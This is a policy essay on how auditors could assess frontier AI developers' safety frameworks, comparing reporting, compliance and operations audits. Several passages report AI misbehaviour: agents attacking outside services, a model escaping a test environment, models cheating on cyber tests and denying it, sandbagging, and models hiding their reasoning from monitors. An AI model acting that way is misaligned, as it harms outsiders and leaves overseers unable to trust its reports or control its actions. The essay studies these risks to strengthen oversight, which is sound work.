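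Much of the company's compliance framework grew out of practices it already followed, so the framework overlaps with its voluntary policy, but a promise could appear in only one of them. Suppose a developer's voluntary policy promises two weeks of testing by outside experts before each release, while its compliance framework promises only "appropriate testing". The developer then releases a model after three days of testing. An auditor under section 4(c) of the FRONTIER Act would assess the developer against the framework it published under that law, and could find that it had complied.

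Illinois auditors would probably start from the same document. The Illinois Act defines a frontier AI framework broadly enough that a voluntary policy might also qualify. But Section 10 requires "a" framework that covers all ten subjects, and a developer that publishes one to meet this requirement has a good argument that its other policies don't count as frameworks.

The voluntary policy could still come into an Illinois audit indirectly. If the developer announced that it had followed its policy when releasing the model, the announcement would be a false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. Section 10 forbids such statements if they are material, so the auditor would have reason to compare the announcement with the testing records. The federal bill's ban on false statements covers only transparency reports, and its compliance audit doesn't cover the ban.

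A verifier under section 5 of the federal bill would have less need to decide which document counts, because the assessment covers a developer's governance practices and safeguards as well as its framework. The verifier could consider the two weeks of testing the developer promised, the three days it actually did, and whether either was long enough.

The same distinctions would apply to OpenAI, whose voluntary safety policy is its Preparedness Framework, first published in 2023. A compliance auditor would test OpenAI against that policy if the company published it as its legally required framework or included its promises in a separate framework published to meet the requirement. Otherwise, OpenAI could depart from the policy without affecting the audit.

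## Choosing the objective for an audit of AI safety processes

After settling which document counts as a developer's framework, an auditor still has to decide which question to answer about it. The same records can justify a clean opinion on one question and an adverse opinion on another.

Suppose a developer's framework requires staff to test every new model on 100 simulated hacking tasks before release. If the model solves more than 20, they must add safeguards, such as checking customers' identities and blocking requests for help with attacks. The developer releases a model without those safeguards on March 2 and reports on March 13 that it solved 12 tasks. The developer's records confirm the score but show that staff ran the test on March 11, nine days after the release. In May, outside testers give the same model better software tools and more time on each task, and it solves 31.

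The jump came from the outsiders working harder to bring out what the model could do, which evaluators call elicitation. Luck doesn't explain it, because a model with a 12% chance of solving each task would solve 31 or more out of 100 in fewer than one in 100,000 runs of the test.

### One test, three audits

A reporting auditor checks whether the developer's published statements about safety are accurate, using a standard for what developers must publish and how they must calculate it. To check the 12% score, the auditor would read the test logs, re-mark a sample of answers and confirm that staff tested the version of the model that customers use. The score is right, so the developer passes. It would have failed if it had falsely claimed to have tested the model before release, or if it had left out the test date under a standard that required the date of every test.

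A compliance auditor checks the developer's conduct against the text of the law and of the developer's own framework. The auditor compares the time of the release with the time of the test, looks for the required approvals, and interviews the people who allowed the release. The late test is a deviation, but the missing safeguards may not be. If the framework requires safeguards only when a model scores above 20% on the developer's own test, the 31% score that outsiders measured doesn't trigger that requirement.

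An operations auditor asks whether the developer's safeguards keep the risk acceptable. This requires a level of acceptable risk to judge against, and here the auditor can use the developer's threshold of 20%. As well as the developer's records, the auditor needs stronger tests, attempts to get around the safeguards, and estimates of who might misuse the model and what damage they could do. Given the score of 31%, the auditor finds that the model is over the threshold and has been available without the extra safeguards since March. Running the developer's test on time wouldn't have helped, because staff would have got 12% in February and released the same model in full compliance.

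| Objective | Question | Yardstick | Material weakness | What a clean opinion leaves unsaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Are the developer's safety statements accurate? | A reporting standard | Staff could publish a seriously misleading statement and nobody would catch it in time | Whether the test was any good, and whether the model is safe |
| Compliance | Did the developer follow the law and its framework? | The text of both | Staff could break an important safety duty and nobody would catch it in time | Whether the rules are strict enough |
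| Operations | Do the safeguards keep risk acceptable? | An agreed level of acceptable risk | Risk could rise above that level and staff would not detect and reduce it in time | Whether the developer kept its promises and described its tests accurately |

### Material weakness in AI safety

Under Section 404, a material weakness is defined by the risk of an error in the accounts, so the term needs a new definition for each objective. Like the original, the definitions in the table treat a weakness as a flaw in the controls and a bad event only as evidence of that flaw.

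The late test may have been one employee's mistake. But if the release software lets staff publish a model with no test result on file, a far more dangerous model could also be released before it is tested, and the compliance auditor should report a material weakness. The reporting auditor might also find a material weakness if a single employee marked the test, typed the 12% figure and published it, even though the figure was correct.

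"In time" must be a stricter standard for AI safety than for accounts. A company can restate accounts that contain an error, but a developer that withdraws a model from its own servers still can't undo an attack or recall weights that someone has copied. A monthly check for missing tests might be enough if the duty is only to file paperwork, but the check has to come before release if the duty is to test dangerous models.

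The accounting threshold for likelihood is also too lenient for operations. Section 404 auditors consider how large a misstatement could be, but if the chance of it is remote, the flaw isn't a material weakness. Suppose a flaw in a developer's safeguards creates a 1% chance each year of an attack that kills 10,000 people. An accountant might well call 1% remote, but the expected toll is 100 deaths a year. A definition of material weakness for operations should include flaws that could cause very large harm, even if the probability is low.

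Someone would still have to choose the numbers. Financial auditors have long experience judging what is material, but according to Brundage and colleagues, AI auditors don't yet agree even on how large a change in a model's capabilities should prompt a new review.

### Where model weights fit

Protecting model weights can serve all three objectives, much as COSO's warehouse fence could serve two. It mainly serves operations, but it also serves compliance if a law requires it, and reporting if the developer tells customers about it, because those statements have to be true.

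Suppose the developer announces that it encrypts its stored weights, and its framework requires two managers to approve every copy. Auditors find encryption on every storage server and two managers' signatures for each of the year's 30 copies, so the developer passes the reporting and compliance audits. But the computers that run the model have to decrypt the weights, and a thief with one administrator's password could copy them from there. An operations auditor would report this as a serious weakness.

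Brundage and colleagues describe a similar gap, in which a company secures its public product well but leaves its research systems more exposed. They note that thieves have already taken AI research secrets from at least two frontier companies. A thief who stole the invented developer's weights could also run the model without its identity checks and request blocking, which work only on the developer's own servers. An operations auditor therefore can't judge the safeguards against hacking without looking at the security of the weights.

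Lawmakers disagree about when unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights should count as a critical safety incident. The FRONTIER Act, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would count any such access, while the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's bill counts it only if it results in death or injury. An auditor who used the Illinois definition could classify the theft of all of a model's weights as less than critical if it had not yet led to death or injury.

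Auditing security also creates some risk, because auditors learn where the weak points are. A study cited by Homewood and colleagues counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. That count isn't limited to auditors, but it is a good reason to let auditors inspect access logs and test defences without giving them a copy of the weights.

### Compliance and vague promises

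Compliance is the easiest of the three objectives to check. Two auditors with the same logs would almost certainly agree that the test was nine days late, and neither would need to know much about hacking. Illinois has mostly chosen this objective. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the state's law as a move from transparency to verification.

But a developer can avoid deviations by promising less, much as a cloud company can in a SOC 2 audit. If the framework had said only that staff would test models "as appropriate", a test nine days after release might have complied. A careful developer with precise rules could therefore get a worse audit report than a careless one with vague rules.

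Many existing frameworks are vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and some had weakened their commitments between versions without a clear justification. The scores depend on the choice of criteria, and they reflect what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. But a compliance auditor would also have to work from the written frameworks.

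Homewood and colleagues warn that reviews of very vague commitments could become box-ticking. A reviewer may also have to report that there is too little information to tell whether a company complied. Saying so is more honest than giving a clean opinion, and it might embarrass the company into writing clearer rules.

Lawmakers could go further and set minimum content for frameworks. The Illinois law and the federal bill already list topics that a framework must cover, but a developer can cover a topic without committing itself to much. A stronger minimum would link each level of danger to a level of protection. Stelling and colleagues recommend a measurable indicator of risk, a measurable indicator of how well the safeguards work, and a commitment to pause if the safeguards fall short. For example, if any credible test gives a score above 20%, the invented developer might have to withdraw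 its model unless its filters block at least 95% of a set of attack requests. The outsiders' 31% would have counted under this rule because it covers any credible test.

Lawmakers could raise the minimum without requiring companies to invent new practices. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that adopted every leading practice among the 12 would score 54%, three times the median. Adopting those practices wouldn't prove its models safe, but it would be hard to argue that requiring them is unrealistic.

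The main risk of a fixed rule is that it goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues point out that standards traditionally take years to update, while AI capabilities can change within months. They also note that companies tend to optimise for whatever an auditor measures. A rule that listed 100 hacking tasks would encourage developers to prepare for those tasks. A better rule would specify the danger and how hard testers must try, and let the auditor choose the tasks.

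### Who a reporting audit protects

A reporting audit mainly helps customers, insurers and investors, who can act on what they read. An accurate report is less useful to other people, such as patients whose hospital buys cloud services. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) describes several incidents in which AI agents harmed or troubled outsiders. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for hosting AI models, and RubyGems, a software service. Anthropic's agents sent a false tip to a real police department, and Google's Gemini broke out of a testing environment and hacked several companies. The police department could not have refused the risk even if it had read an accurate safety report.

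A regulator could read the report on the public's behalf and intervene, but in the hacking example, the accurate figure of 12% would probably have reassured the regulator.

A stricter reporting standard would fix part of this if it required developers to publish every serious test result, including bad ones, and to correct old figures within a set time. The developer would then have had to publish the 31% soon after the outsiders found it, and a reporting auditor could fail the developer for leaving the 12% uncorrected. Readers would still have to work out how dangerous a score of 31% is.

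Auditors need to know that test logs are genuine and complete whichever objective lawmakers choose, because compliance and operations audits both rely on those logs.

### How far safety tests can support an operations opinion

Only an operations audit directly assesses whether a model is likely to hurt people, but it lacks a clear standard for how much risk is acceptable. All 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and they often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. The operations auditor in the hacking example could borrow a threshold of 20%, but nobody has shown that a model is safe at 19% and dangerous at 21%. The federal bill's definition of acceptable risk also leaves auditors plenty of room to disagree.

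Even with an agreed standard, auditors would have to rely on tests that can mislead them. A score shows what a model did under certain conditions, and stronger elicitation may reveal further capabilities. Brundage and colleagues say that an audit at their lowest level of assurance, typically a few weeks' work, can't detect capabilities that need sophisticated elicitation. Their example of a reasonable conclusion at that level is that a three-week evaluation found no evidence that the system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks, which is a much weaker claim than that the risk is acceptable.

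Models can also cheat. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reported that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested five frontier models for cheating on cyber tasks. All five cheated, and most wouldn't admit it when asked. AISI warned that its monitor may have missed some cases, so its counts are lower bounds. In one test that was impossible because of a set-up mistake, a model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. Cheating may make a model look more skilled than it is, while deliberate underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging, would make it look safer than it is. An auditor therefore has to study both a model's score and how the model got it.

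Realistic tests can be dangerous. In one cyber evaluation, AISI's agents took sustained action against real people that went beyond their task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the agents had internet access because a real attacker would have it. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened the controls on internet access and added live monitoring. By October it could resume most of its evaluation work. Tighter controls are sensible, but they could make some tests less like a real attack.

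The evidence on safeguards is more encouraging, though it still doesn't support an opinion that a model is safe. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that the time AISI's testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose about 40-fold between generations of models, from minutes to several hours. The testers still got past the safeguards of every system they tried. An auditor could usefully report how many hours a safeguard withstood attack, as safe-makers advertise how long a safe resists a drill. How many hours are enough depends on the attacker and what the model can do.

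Some dangers only appear after release, so developers also monitor models in use. Often, another AI model reviews an agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes as it works. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they expected and that developers can't yet guarantee their systems will behave as intended. According to AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood.

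OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports similar trends. It links better basic training to a greater ability to reason without writing the reasoning down, and finds that later training can give models more control over what they write. The researchers call these measures imperfect, but expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent. This matters for audits because OpenAI describes the ability to monitor its models as a core pillar of its safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe enough.

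Monitoring is still useful. An auditor could stage 200 forbidden actions and find that the monitor catches 188 of them, or 94%, which would be a solid finding about those actions and that version of the model. But three months later the developer may release a model that is better at hiding its reasoning, so an annual operations opinion that relied on the 94% could be out of date for most of the year. The audited product may also not be the developer's riskiest. Brundage and colleagues warn that a developer may have internal models with fewer restrictions than the public version.

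### The SEC's reasons, applied to AI

In 2003 the SEC gave three reasons for limiting Sarbanes-Oxley control audits to financial reporting: the statute, the cost, and accountants' customary practice. A new statute on AI safety audits will set the limits of those audits, because auditors will test what the law requires and companies will resist paying for more.

The cost argument is weaker for AI because the laws cover only a few very large companies. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a limited audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000. A more thorough audit lasting several months might cost $1 million or more, and continuous audits might cost several million dollars a year. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum for the Illinois audit, $600,000 is 0.12% of revenue. Early estimates for Section 404 were far too low, but ten times this figure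 would still be only 1.2% of revenue. The estimates leave out the time of the developer's own safety staff, which may be harder to replace than money.

Of these arguments, the one from custom applies best to AI safety audits, at least for operations. Homewood and colleagues compared several types of firm that could review a developer's compliance. The four largest accounting firms have long experience of compliance work but know little about frontier AI. Specialist evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research know the models well but had no experience of compliance reviews. For their more ambitious version of a review, they suggest a joint team, which could cover both subjects.

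A joint team would still lack agreed criteria for an operations opinion. Brundage and colleagues say that no universally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria exist for frontier AI audits, and that the two highest levels of assurance they propose aren't yet feasible. A law that required auditors to give a public opinion on acceptable risk next year would force them to invent the method while staking their reputations on it.

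Internal auditors could try out some methods first. Under the EU's code of practice, companies should make the board or an equivalent body responsible for assurance that their risk management is adequate. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) examines how a company's own auditors could provide that assurance. Because these auditors work for the company, outsiders shouldn't treat their conclusions as independent. Seven of the 12 frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored got zero for involving internal auditors, so even this step would be new for many developers.

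### Separate opinions, and findings without one

Lawmakers could require a separate opinion on each objective, just as auditors of federal grants give a separate opinion on each major programme. The hypothetical developer would then get a clean opinion on its published score and an adverse one on its release testing, which would make clear that the clean opinion isn't a verdict on safety. The law should require the developer to publish both opinions together, because it might otherwise advertise the clean one and not mention the other.

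Where an opinion isn't yet possible, auditors could report findings without an overall conclusion, as the accountants who checked American banks' insider loans did in the 1990s. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) suggests something similar for the risk that a model secretly works against its developer. It breaks the problem into four claims a developer must be able to make: that training didn't reward such subversion, that strong tests suggest the model has no tendency towards it, that the model never attempted it inside the company, and that someone would notice if the model reasoned about doing so. Outside evaluators with deep access could check each claim separately. They might confirm the third from internal logs and find the fourth doubtful, without combining the answers into a grade.

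The drawback is that readers have to decide how serious the findings are, and they can miss the most important one in a long list. Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit report state its scope, what it left out and why, how confident the auditor is, and what the developer should fix. They also argue that auditors should draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason. Otherwise, a developer could get a better report by hiding evidence of problems.

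The best choice for now is probably to set minimum content for frameworks and require auditors to give opinions on reporting and compliance, but only findings on operations. Auditors could give opinions on narrower operational subjects once they have a usable standard. Security of model weights is a good candidate, because banks and cloud companies already pay outsiders to test their defences. Auditors should not give an opinion on a model's overall risk until there is an agreed level of acceptable risk and tests can show whether a developer has met it.

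A developer might ignore a finding that comes with no opinion, so the law should attach consequences to the most important findings. For example, if a credible outside test puts a model above the developer's own threshold, the law could give the developer seven days to add the promised safeguards or withdraw the model. The operations auditor would only have to report the score of 31%. The compliance auditor would then determine whether the developer acted within the seven days.
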